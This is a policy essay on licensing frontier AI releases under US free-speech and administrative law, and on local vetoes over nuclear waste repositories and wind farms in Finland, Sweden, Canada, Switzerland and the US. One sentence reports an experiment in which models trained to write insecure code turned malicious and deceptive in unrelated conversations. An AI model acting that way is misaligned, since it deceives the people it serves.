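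Text that a model generates is a harder case, but Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's speech, even if it doesn't turn out quite as the user intended. Listeners have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would treat the model itself as a speaker, because corporations have rights as associations of people, which a model is not.

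Lawyers and judges disagree about whether AI-generated text is protected speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues against protection in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If Salib's view prevailed, a release licence would face much less legal difficulty. But the Supreme Court has not decided the question, and Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to write a law that would survive even if the outputs are protected.

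A court would then ask what kind of restraint the licence was. A classic prior restraint is an outright ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard that came out of the case, the government had to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher think that a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet this standard, and might fail because the government could not yet prove such a definite danger.

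They regard a release licence as an administrative prior restraint, which courts permit only if the authority has clear standards and decides promptly, courts can review the decision, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. An open public-interest test would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. The 1943 ruling allowed a vague test partly because frequencies were scarce, but one company's release of a model does not prevent another company from releasing its own.

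The fourth safeguard reverses the usual rule that a licence applicant must prove its case, so an authority might have to license a model whose test results were ambiguous. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results. The authority would then have to use those results to show that the model was too dangerous to release.

The safeguards are unnecessary if the licence is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. A rule that developers must protect their weights from theft applies regardless of a model's output. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for growing a dangerous virus depends on the content of its output, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts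 little more speech than necessary. For a content-neutral rule, the government need only show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest.

Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even strict scrutiny if it targeted severe dangers. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They expect judges to apply this precedent more readily to assistance with biological weapons than to a more speculative risk, such as humans losing control of AI. Courts have also upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns and for simulating nuclear reactions, generally because of what the software could do.

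The main objection is that a safety test could censor speech indirectly. Developers poorly understand how training changes a model. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure computer code became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations, so training a model to pass a government test might also change how it discusses politics. Mark and Scher reply that safety tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, and that better training methods could reduce the side effects. Their reply is stronger for a system that can break into a computer network by itself than for one that only answers questions. Even for the first kind of system, a legislature would be unwise to assume that a court will accept the distinction between conduct and speech.

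### Authority from Congress, and the time rules take

An American agency also needs clear authority to create a licence. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022, an agency must point to clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require licences for frontier models in general.

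They also doubt that a president could forbid a company to publish weights under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. An order under the Act might require cloud companies to give certain customers priority. But the Act's purpose is to obtain scarce goods, and weights are not scarce, because anyone with a copy can make another.

Once Congress has acted, the agency must still write rules and explain them. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence. This is a useful limit on discretion, but the procedure can be slow. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment,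 and a second White House review can last another 90 days. Together these stages could take eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments.

Getting a standard form for developers approved could take longer than issuing the rule itself. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The steps Mark and Scher list add up to 208 days, and the White House budget office then has up to 60 days for its review. An agency that changed its questions whenever a new kind of model appeared might have to repeat the process each time.

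Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. This would let the agency keep up with the technology, but outsiders would lose a chance to spot a vague or politically motivated criterion before it took effect. The ABC dispute shows why that loss would be serious. Congress could instead require public comment on the main criteria but let the agency update technical tests immediately. The agency would then take comments on each update, which would expire unless the agency confirmed it. Dropping White House review is easier to justify, because the review gives a president another chance to influence the criteria.

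### What a developer is owed

The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A court decides how much process someone is owed by weighing the importance of what that person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

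A company has a right to a hearing only if it has a legitimate claim to what it might lose. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that a university lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it, because the contract had promised him nothing further. Mark and Scher infer that a developer probably has no such claim to a model that doesn't exist yet. But a company that had spent heavily on preparations might argue otherwise, so the statute should specify when the entitlement begins.

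A developer that already holds a licence has a much stronger claim. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI authority would probably have to give a developer a similar hearing before revoking its licence. But courts allow the government to act first in an emergency, such as when it seizes diseased food. If a licensed model were helping criminals attack hospitals, the authority could probably suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

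Mark and Scher favour licences that lapse without timely renewal, because these do not entitle a company indefinitely. This would suit models whose risks change quickly, but frequent renewals would give officials more chances to pressure a developer. ABC's licences lasted for years, and it still faced an early review. A statute could set a short fixed term and let the authority bring the review forward only if it found new evidence of a listed danger.

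Developers could also complain of unequal treatment. In one case, a village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court held that she could sue if the village had no rational basis for the difference, even though she belonged to no protected group. An AI authority that repeatedly refused one company would need a record showing that the company's models had failed tests that others passed.

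### Drafting a narrower power

The most important step is to replace "the public interest" with a closed list of criteria. For example, a statute could require the authority to grant a licence if the developer has secured the model's weights and completed specified tests, and the model has not been shown to offer serious help with any listed harm. A legislature that also wants to consider benefits could follow Norway, making safety a separate condition and listing the questions about benefit. It should then say how much benefits count. If it can't agree on how much, it should leave benefits out, because the authority would otherwise have to settle the disagreement case by case.

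The authority should publish its reasons for every decision, including approvals, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Developers could then see whether it treated similar models alike. The US government did not explain why it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, so other companies could not learn what would satisfy the government.

Deadlines need care because automatic approval might do harm. An authority might have 60 days to decide on a complete application. If it needed longer, it might have to ask a judge for a short extension and show evidence of a listed danger. The developer would not have to wait indefinitely, and a model whose weights nobody could recall would not be released merely because an official had missed a deadline.

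A ban on content conditions should forbid the authority from considering a model's political opinions or its treatment of any public figure or party. It would need a narrow exception for instructions that help people cause the listed harms. It should also cover supposedly voluntary promises, because a company can offer what an agency might not lawfully demand, as Skydance did with its ombudsman. The ban should also apply when a developer changes owners, renews its licence or comes under investigation. It would be easier to enforce if officials had to publish any contact with the White House about a pending application.

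Finally, the statute should name a court that can hear urgent challenges to the authority's decision to open a review, as well as to the result. If developers could challenge only the result, a developer might change its model to please an official and never receive a refusal it could appeal. The judge should be able to examine secret test results in private and decide whether they support the authority's reasons.

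## Giving a host community a veto: nuclear waste and wind power

Clear criteria and a quick appeal protect a company from an unfair refusal, but they do little for a town that doesn't want the company's project, because officials may apply every criterion correctly and still approve it. A local veto lets the town block the project. Municipalities in Finland and Sweden have agreed to host repositories for spent nuclear fuel, even though it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, while many Swedish municipalities have vetoed wind turbines.

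### Finland's early vote

TVO, a power company with reactors at Olkiluoto on Finland's west coast, began looking for a burial site in the 1980s. It narrowed a large number of areas to 85, partly by considering who owned the land and whether the municipality might accept a repository. In 1987 it chose five for preliminary study. Its approach was still mainly technical, and it met opposition in every municipality it selected.

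The Nuclear Energy Act of the same year gave the host municipality a veto, so TVO had to win a town's agreement as well as find suitable rock. A company needs a "decision in principle" before it can get a construction licence. The government makes this decision if it finds that the project serves "the overall good of society", which is a public-interest finding. It considers whether the country needs the facility, whether the site is suitable and how the project would affect the environment. It can't approve the project unless the municipality consents and STUK, the radiation and nuclear safety authority, sees no basic obstacle to safety. Parliament then upholds or cancels the decision but can't amend it.

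Finnish politicians have sometimes used these powers to refuse. In 1993 Parliament rejected a decision in principle for a fifth reactor. In 2010 the government found that two proposed reactors served the overall good of society but that a third, at Loviisa, did not. It also refused the extra repository space that the third reactor would have needed.

TVO and Fortum, which owns the Loviisa plant, founded Posiva in 1995 to bury their spent fuel. A new law was about to end the export of Loviisa's spent fuel to Russia, so both companies needed a site in Finland. Posiva studied Olkiluoto, two inland sites and, from 1997, Loviisa. By then it regarded the municipal council's approval as decisive, and it negotiated with Eurajoki, the municipality that includes Olkiluoto. Posiva agreed to lease a manor house from Eurajoki and to finance a new centre for older residents. The council approved the deal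 on 9 May 1999. Posiva applied for its decision in principle 17 days later, naming Olkiluoto as the only site.

Eurajoki's council consented to the repository in January 2000, by 20 votes to 7. The government issued the decision in principle that December, for 4,000 tonnes of spent fuel, and Parliament upheld it on 18 May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. A year later Parliament upheld another decision that added 2,500 tonnes from a planned reactor.

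Posiva still needed licences to build and operate the repository. It applied for a construction licence in 2012 and received it in November 2015. It applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the ministry asked STUK for its opinion by the end of 2023. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that the ministry had to extend that deadline three times because Posiva changed parts of its design during the review. In particular, Posiva had replaced the clay meant to slow the escape of radioactive material and had to show how the new clay would perform over tens of thousands of years.

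The government may grant the licence only if STUK supports it. STUK gave its support on 4 August 2026, in *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*. On 22 October the government licensed Posiva to operate the repository until the end of 2070, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports. It is the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, according to finanzen.at's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). Posiva has not given a starting date and can't bury anything until STUK has inspected the facility.

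Finland's government sent Parliament a bill for a new Nuclear Energy Act on 12 March 2026 that would also change who makes the decision in principle. According to Verkkouutiset's *Ydinräjähdekielto säilyy ennallaan uuden ydinenergialain esityksessä* (2026), the government would make the decision alone and send Parliament a report. A ministry would decide on the smallest reactors, those with a thermal output of up to 50 megawatts. Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*, an earlier article on the draft, describes the change as an end to decades of parliamentary control over nuclear expansion.

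World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* gives 1 January 2027 as the intended starting date for the new legislation. By 2 December, STUK's *IAEA:n arvio* (2026) described the legislation as renewed in 2026. The government promised to safeguard municipalities' opportunities to participate and have influence, which is a vaguer commitment than a veto. If Parliament did not vote on projects, a municipal council with a veto would be the only elected assembly that could stop one.

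### Sweden's late vote

Sweden's nuclear companies gave the same job to a joint company, SKB. In the early 1990s SKB invited municipalities to let it study whether they were suitable. Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities without nuclear plants, agreed to a study, but their residents voted in referendums in 1995 and 1997 against letting SKB continue. SKB left both and concentrated on areas with or near existing nuclear facilities.

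One was Östhammar, which includes the Forsmark nuclear plant and, since 1988, a repository for waste that is less radioactive. According to the municipality, SKB asked in 1995 to investigate there. After detailed studies at Forsmark and in Oskarshamn, another municipality with a nuclear plant, SKB chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for permission in March 2011.

Two Swedish laws applied to the project. The Nuclear Activities Act deals with radiation safety, while the Environmental Code also covers matters such as noise and the protection of nature. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *The licensing process* explains that municipalities have a veto under the Code, which lets the government permit a nuclear facility only if the municipal council has approved it. SKB planned to build part of the system in Oskarshamn, so it needed that municipality's approval as well as Östhammar's.

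The Code makes an exception for the storage and disposal of nuclear waste, though not for reactors. The government may override the council if the facility is exceptionally important to the nation, unless another site would be more suitable or a municipality with a suitable site would probably accept the facility. So Östhammar's legal position was weaker than Eurajoki's, but Oskarshamn's willingness to host the repository gave Östhammar some protection. The government never had to override Östhammar's council, and it would have struggled to justify doing so while another candidate was available. In the United States, Congress had the final say, and it approved the Yucca Mountain repository in 2002 over Nevada's objection.

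Sweden's review also exposed a scientific dispute that received little attention in Finland. Both countries plan to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them more than 400 metres down in hard rock. The method depends on copper corroding extremely slowly without oxygen. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported experiments in which copper seemed to corrode anyway, by taking oxygen from water. SKB and Posiva replied that a repeat of the experiment had shown no corrosion, and the two sides disputed whether the test conditions had been right.

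In January 2018 the court reviewing the application advised the government to approve it only if SKB produced more evidence that the canisters would last. Östhammar called off a local referendum planned for that spring, and SKB supplied further analysis the following year. Oskarshamn's council approved its part of the project in 2018, and Östhammar's approved its part in October 2020.

The government approved the repository under both laws on 27 January 2022. One of its conditions is that SKB must meet the municipalities every year to discuss environmental questions. The court granted the detailed environmental permit in October 2024, and SKB started work on the site in January 2025. The radiation safety authority must still approve an updated safety analysis before each major stage, including construction of the repository itself, trial operation and final closure.

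### Canada's volunteers and Switzerland's lost veto

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear waste producers fund, invited communities to volunteer to host the waste, and 22 did. By 2024 it had narrowed the search to two areas of Ontario. One was South Bruce, a farming municipality near a large nuclear plant, where a narrow majority of voters supported the project that October. The other was in the north-west of the province, where the organisation wanted the agreement of both the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community. It chose the north-western site in November 2024, after both had agreed to proceed.

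Wabigoon Lake agreed only to further study of the site, and planned to assess the project itself alongside the federal licensing process. The site is some 40 kilometres from Ignace, so it was unclear who counted as a host. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is in its territory too, went to court because the organisation had not sought its consent in the same way.

In Switzerland, the small canton of Nidwalden lost its veto over nuclear waste disposal after using it. In the 1990s a company wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste inside the Wellenberg, a mountain in Nidwalden, and needed the canton's permission to use the ground there. Voters in Wolfenschiessen, the village at the site, accepted the project in 1994, but the canton's voters rejected it in 1995. In 2002 they also rejected a more modest plan for an exploratory tunnel.

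The next year the Swiss parliament passed a Nuclear Energy Act that removed the cantons' veto. The host canton now helps prepare the decision, but the national government and parliament make it. Opponents can collect signatures to force a national referendum, but people living near the repository would be a tiny minority of the voters. In 2022 the waste company proposed a site north of Zurich, mainly because of its geology. Nobody is now proposing to use the Wellenberg, which is the outcome Nidwalden wanted.

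### Wind turbines in Sweden

Swedish municipalities have also held a veto over onshore wind farms since 2009. A council need not give a reason for refusing, and it can wait to refuse until the developer has spent years on environmental studies. By one consultancy's count, councils refused well over half of the turbines proposed to them in 2021. The contrast with the repositories is surprising, because a turbine may be noisy and spoil a view but will not contaminate groundwater in 10,000 years.

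One explanation is that the host municipality gets little in return. A Swedish wind farm needs few permanent workers, and the property tax on its turbines goes to the state. Wind farms in Finland also depend on the municipality, which controls land-use planning, but there the municipality collects the property tax, and councils have generally been more welcoming. Tax is probably only part of the reason, because much Finnish development has been in thinly populated areas and wind power has divided political parties more sharply in Sweden.

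Swedish governments have tried to change when councils decide and what they gain. In 2022 Parliament rejected a bill that would have required councils to give a binding answer early in the process. An official inquiry proposed in 2023 that wind farms should pay their neighbours, and later reform efforts have also focused on paying neighbours and municipalities. Such payments would leave the veto in place but give councils more reason not to use it.

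### Why some communities agreed

Eurajoki and Östhammar had hosted nuclear plants for decades. Many residents worked at the plant or knew someone who did, and could judge its owners from experience. Much of the spent fuel was already there, in pools that needed cooling and guarding. If the fuel had nowhere else to go, refusing a repository would leave it at the surface. Storuman, Malå and Nidwalden had no nuclear plants and could keep the waste away by voting no.

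A community doesn't need a nuclear past to consent. Ignace has no reactor, but it had lost mining jobs and residents, so it had reason to want a project that would employ people for generations. Its consent is harder to interpret because a town with few other prospects may agree to a risk that a richer one would refuse. Critics of such bargains worry that hazardous projects will always end up in poor places, but a rule that stopped poor towns from accepting them would also deprive those towns of the jobs.

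#### Money

Posiva's manor lease and centre for older people were small compared with the cost of a repository. Eurajoki also collects property tax from the nuclear facilities. In Sweden, SKB and its owners agreed in 2009 to fund development in both candidate municipalities, with about three-quarters of the benefit going to the one that did not get the repository. This made it harder to say that Östhammar had sold its consent and gave Oskarshamn less reason to resent losing.

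Offering money can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents near the Wellenberg. Just over half said they would accept the repository in their community. When the researchers added an offer of yearly payments to each resident, only about a quarter said they would. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that people who had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty became less willing once it looked like a sale. But Wolfenschiessen's voters accepted the real project, with compensation, the following year, so survey answers may not predict how people will vote.

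Payments for damage or clean-up are less likely to look like a bribe. Finland's nuclear companies pay into a state fund that covers waste disposal if a company fails to do it. At the end of 2019 the fund held €2.6 billion, and burying the fuel and dismantling the plants was estimated to cost €3.3 billion. A town is more likely to trust a promise about the next hundred years if the money does not depend on the company surviving that long.

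#### When to vote, and whether a town can change its mind

Eurajoki voted nearly 27 years before Posiva got its operating licence. An early vote keeps a developer from spending heavily on a site that the town will refuse, but it also forces the town to decide before the design and safety analysis are complete. When Posiva changed its clay, Eurajoki had to rely on STUK to judge whether the new material was safe, because the town had no veto at the later licensing stages.

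Östhammar voted much later, after nearly ten years of formal review, and could take the argument about copper into account. But by then SKB had been investigating the area for many years. A developer in that position has a lot to lose, which gives the municipality strong bargaining power. This can be healthy if the municipality uses it to get better monitoring, but less so if a council demands more just because the developer can't easily leave. Sweden's wind developers also face a late vote but usually can't offer the municipality as much.

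A community's right to withdraw during the search for a site may matter more than the date of the final vote, because people may be readier to begin talking if they know they can stop. Swedish municipalities could let SKB study them without promising to accept a repository, and Storuman and Malå showed that a refusal would be honoured. Wabigoon Lake similarly agreed to more study without making a final decision.

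A legislature could give a town two votes for this reason. The first would let the developer investigate the site. The second would come after the regulator had published its safety finding but before construction, and the town could refuse only if it gave reasons or if the design had changed substantially. After construction begins, the safety regulator should keep the power to stop the project, but the town probably should not, because nobody would invest in a facility that any new council could close. With a repository, though, no council can consent on behalf of everyone who will live there, because its designers want the canisters to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years.

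#### Experts the town can question

A veto is of limited use to a town that can't understand the developer's proposal. Since 1995 Östhammar has had its own organisation of local politicians and civil servants to review documents, advise the municipal board and inform the public. Sweden's nuclear waste fund helped pay for this work and for environmental groups to take part in the review. Some of those groups made the copper dispute much harder for SKB to ignore.

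Finland depended more on its regulator, STUK, which says that it and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years overseeing the repository since 2000. Eurajoki, with about 9,000 residents, could never have done that work itself. It could rely on STUK if the regulator was competent and independent, but it would have had few ways to tell if STUK was wrong.

#### Trust, and what silence proves

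Finns generally trust their state and its experts, and this probably helped Posiva. Social scientists who have studied the project find that the public played little part in it. Posiva carried out the environmental assessment before it applied for a decision in principle. Few people took part, and the discussion started from the assumption that the waste would be buried deep underground. The assessment was only advisory, and one researcher, Hokkanen, concluded in 2002 that the project was too big for the assessment to change the result.

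Critics also argue that Finland had too few independent experts to challenge the companies and STUK, and that journalists relied on both for information. After Posiva chose Olkiluoto, the protest movements in the other candidate municipalities faded. In Eurajoki, local opponents had little left to fight for once the council decided not to use its veto. The council had approved the project by almost three to one, but Matti Kojo and colleagues reported in 2012 that 42 per cent of Eurajoki's residents favoured the repository and 36 per cent opposed it.

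The usual reply is that Finland made the decision through elected bodies, which most Finns regard as legitimate. Voters could hold Eurajoki's councillors to account, as well as the members of Parliament, who supported the project almost unanimously. People who trust a regulator may reasonably choose not to attend public hearings. Finland also strengthened its environmental assessment rules in 2017, and the ministry promised to consult the public on the operating licence, the first such consultation for a Finnish nuclear facility.

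This is a good defence of the decision's legitimacy, but it does not show that the discussion was adequate. Eurajoki's voters have elected several councils since 2000, but those councils could not have withdrawn the town's consent. Finland and Sweden also planned to use essentially the same canister, yet only Sweden had a prolonged public argument about the copper. Finland got its repository sooner, but its people had less opportunity to hear from qualified critics before they agreed. That will have turned out well for them only if STUK is right.

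### Hosts chosen because they might agree

These cases don't show how often communities in general would accept a hazardous facility. TVO considered municipal acceptance when it cut its list of areas to 85. SKB left the municipalities that refused and went to places with nuclear plants. Canada considered only communities that had come forward. The least willing places had dropped out before the final votes, so favourable results were likely even if most towns in each country would have said no.

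Suppose a country has 100 municipalities with suitable rock, and five of them would accept a repository. A developer could ask one after another until one agreed, even though 95 would refuse. With the same level of support, a wind industry that needed sites in 60 of those municipalities would find only five. Part of the difference between waste and wind may therefore be that Finland and Sweden needed one repository each, while Sweden needs turbines in many places.

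The selection also makes it hard to tell what caused consent. Eurajoki had nuclear jobs, tax revenue, spent fuel already in storage, a trusted regulator and an early vote, and nobody can say which of these were necessary. Östhammar shares most of them. It would be risky to conclude from two Nordic municipalities that a better regulator or a new centre for older people would have changed minds in Nidwalden. Ignace and Wabigoon Lake differ more from the others, but nobody has built anything there yet, and Wabigoon Lake has not finished its own assessment.

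A developer that chooses a site because the community is willing may also end up with a worse one. This was less of a problem in Finland and Sweden, where hard old rock is common and the plans rely heavily on canisters and clay. Switzerland has fewer good sites. A veto is easiest to justify when a project needs only one of many suitable sites, because one community's refusal then does little harm to the rest of the country. The same reasoning may apply to some data centres, though a company in a hurry will not want to approach many communities.

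## Settling conflicts between local, state and national decisions

When a host community refuses a project that the national government wants, the law has to specify whose decision prevails. An absolute veto, such as Eurajoki's, makes the refusal final. The law can instead let a higher body override the refusal, as Sweden's government may do for nuclear waste in exceptional cases. It can also limit the veto to stated grounds, so that a state could refuse a pipeline because it would pollute a river but not because it would carry gas. Or it can let the host argue its case but give it no veto, as Switzerland has done since 2003. Preemption, which some American politicians want for state laws on AI, removes the state or local power to regulate.

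An absolute veto gives the host community the most protection, but it can leave a hazard in worse places. Suppose a country stores toxic waste in 70 ageing sheds and has three good sites for a permanent store. If all three towns refuse, the waste stays in the sheds, even though the people living beside them had no vote. A national override is meant to prevent this, but it may not get the site built. In 2002 the US Congress lawfully overrode Nevada's veto of a nuclear waste repository by a wide margin, and the repository has still not been built.

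### Nevada's veto and the vote to override it

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Energy Department to find a burial site for the country's spent nuclear fuel. The department considered nine sites in six states, and by 1986 had narrowed the list to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State. The Act also provided for a second repository, probably in the east, but the department shelved that search after protests there.

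In December 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in what Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill". There was a technical case for this, since the department's comparison had ranked the site first and studying all three in detail would have cost billions. But the other two sites were in Texas, the home state of the Speaker of the House, and Washington State, the home state of the House majority leader, while Nevada had a tiny delegation and no nuclear power plant.

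Nevada could veto the site by having its governor or legislature send Congress a notice of disapproval, with reasons, within 60 days after the president recommended the site. If neither did, the site would be approved. A notice would stop the project unless Congress overrode it with a joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* explains that Congress had to pass the resolution within the first 90 days of continuous session after the disapproval.

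By 2002 the department had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion on its studies, according to PBS (2002). The site is 90 miles from Las Vegas, then one of the fastest-growing areas in the country. President George W. Bush recommended it on 15 February, and Governor Kenny Guinn sent his notice of disapproval on 8 April. On 8 May the House voted 306 to 117 to override him. On 9 July the Senate voted 60 to 39 on the main procedural question and then approved the site by voice vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site*. Bush signed the one-sentence resolution, *Public Law 107-200* (2002), on 23 July, two days before Congress's deadline for overriding the governor.

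The Act made the override fairly easy. Special rules prevented the Senate's Democratic leaders, who opposed the resolution, from keeping it off the floor. Each house needed only a simple majority, and many members came from states that wanted to send their reactors' spent fuel elsewhere. Nevada would probably have won under a two-thirds requirement, because the resolution had the support of 72 per cent of those voting in the House but only 61 per cent in the Senate's procedural vote.

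### Why the override did not produce a repository

The override only let the Energy Department apply to the NRC for permission to start construction, and the NRC still had to make a safety finding. The law gave the department 90 days to apply, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 10134*. Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002) reported that the department planned to take until December 2004, but it did not apply until June 2008.

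The delay arose partly because Congress had approved the site before the science was ready. The League of Conservation Voters' *Yucca Mountain*, a page by a group that opposed the project, notes that government auditors had counted 293 significant unresolved technical issues in December 2001. The official board that reviewed the work had called the technical basis for the department's forecasts "weak to moderate". In 2004 a federal court struck down the rule that limited radiation from the site for only 10,000 years, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the government to look much further ahead. The government had to write a new standard covering a million years.

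Meanwhile Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the repository, became Senate majority leader in 2007. Barack Obama also opposed it when he campaigned for president in 2008, and Nevada was a state he needed to win. In 2010 his Energy Department tried to withdraw the licence application. An NRC licensing board ruled that the department could not withdraw it, but Congress stopped funding the project in 2011 and the NRC suspended its review.

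In 2013 a court ordered the NRC to continue its review with the roughly $11 million it had left. That was enough for the staff to finish their safety evaluation in January 2015, but not for the hearing, in which Nevada and other parties had raised about 300 objections. The staff concluded that the design met most of the requirements but advised against authorising construction, partly because the department lacked the land and water rights it needed. Congress had never permanently set aside the land. Nevada's state engineer had refused the water, which the state could still do after Congress overrode its earlier refusal.

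A repository needs funding every year for decades, so after Nevada lost the 2002 vote on the site, it needed to win only one of the later votes on funding. PBS (2002) quoted the chairman of the commission that governs Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, as saying after the Senate vote, "we lost a battle, but we will win the war". The first Trump administration asked for money to resume the licensing, and Congress refused. Nye County, which contains the mountain and hoped for jobs, has generally wanted the NRC to finish its review. The project might have gone differently if Congress had given the veto to Nye County instead of the state.

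The federal government spent about $15 billion on the project. It had also contracted to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998, and has paid them damages ever since for storing the fuel themselves. By the early 2020s these payments had cost taxpayers more than $10 billion, and the Energy Department expected to owe about $30 billion more. Electricity customers had separately paid for disposal through a small charge on nuclear power, until a court ended the charge because the government no longer had a credible plan. The fund set up with that money holds more than $40 billion.

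The override explains only part of this. In the early 1990s a federal negotiator looked for a volunteer to host spent fuel, but no candidate both agreed and won its state's support, so an absolute veto might also have left the country without a repository. New Mexico, however, has hosted a deep repository for waste from nuclear weapons production since 1999. The state fought parts of that project in court, and it still issues a permit that covers the hazardous chemicals in the waste. It can use the permit to demand changes without having to stop the whole project.

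Yucca Mountain is still the only site the Nuclear Waste Policy Act allows the government to develop. But federal policy has mostly been to look for a willing host since a presidential commission recommended that approach in 2012. In January 2026 the Energy Department asked states whether they wanted to host "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could combine fuel factories and reprocessing with waste disposal. The added industry might attract a state that would refuse a repository alone. But expressing interest gives a state no legal right to withdraw later, which a cautious governor would want after Congress singled out Nevada in 1987.

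### Money for the states, radiation for the NRC

States have more power to refuse reactors than to refuse repositories, provided they do so for legally valid reasons. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. Two power companies challenged the ban, arguing that Congress had reserved nuclear regulation for the federal government.

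The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, in *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Justice Byron White's opinion said that only the NRC may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but that states keep their traditional power over electricity companies, including questions of need, cost and land use. A state that banned reactors because it thought them unsafe would be intruding on the NRC's authority.

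California said its reason was economic. If spent fuel had nowhere to go, storage pools might fill up and force plants to close early, and customers would pay for the loss. The court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, reasoning that doing so would achieve little because Congress had left states free to block new reactors on economic grounds anyway. Half a century later, the federal government hasn't opened a repository, so California's condition is still unmet.

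This division is easy to get around, because a legislature that fears radiation can hold hearings about costs and state an economic purpose in the preamble. If two states passed identical bans out of fear of radiation, only the state whose legislators admitted that motive would lose in court.

The court returned to the problem in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia, which had banned uranium mining in the 1980s. The Atomic Energy Act puts the NRC in charge of uranium only after it leaves the ground. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about the next steps, in which a mill extracts the uranium and leaves radioactive waste behind, and that those steps were under the NRC's authority.

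Virginia won by 6 votes to 3, but the six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought that judges should not investigate legislators' motives at all in such a case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others took a narrower view: mining was outside the NRC's field, and banning it did not count as regulating milling just because it left mills with nothing to process. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that a state could not use a ban on one activity to control the radiation hazards of another. After this case, a state has a stronger legal position if it bans an activity that federal law has left to it than if it relies on having an acceptable motive, because a court can tell what a law covers more easily than why 140 legislators voted for it.

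### Licensed storage in Texas and New Mexico

Private companies proposed to store spent fuel above ground in the south-west until the government found a repository. In September 2021 the NRC licensed Interim Storage Partners to keep up to 5,000 metric tons in Andrews County, Texas. In 2023 it licensed Holtec to build a similar facility about 40 miles away in New Mexico. Neither state had a statutory veto like Nevada's, because Congress wrote that veto for federal sites. Texas passed a law against such storage days before the NRC licensed the Andrews County site, and New Mexico passed one in 2023.

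Texas and Fasken, a company with land and oil interests in the area, asked a federal appeals court to cancel the Texas licence. The court did so in August 2023, holding that the NRC had no authority to license private storage away from reactors. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025. The main reason, quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *High court finds Texas, Fasken not eligible to challenge NRC license* (2025), was that neither challenger had been a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. Texas had submitted comments but had not asked to become a party, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to become one.

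Gorsuch objected in dissent that both challengers were entitled to be heard in court (American Nuclear Society, *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case*, 2025). His complaint has some force, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both grants the licence and decides, at least at first, who may become a party and later challenge it. The majority answered that anyone the NRC turns away can ask a court to review that refusal. A state that wants to preserve its rights therefore has to join the case early and pay for lawyers and experts, because a letter of protest is not enough. The court did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage at all.

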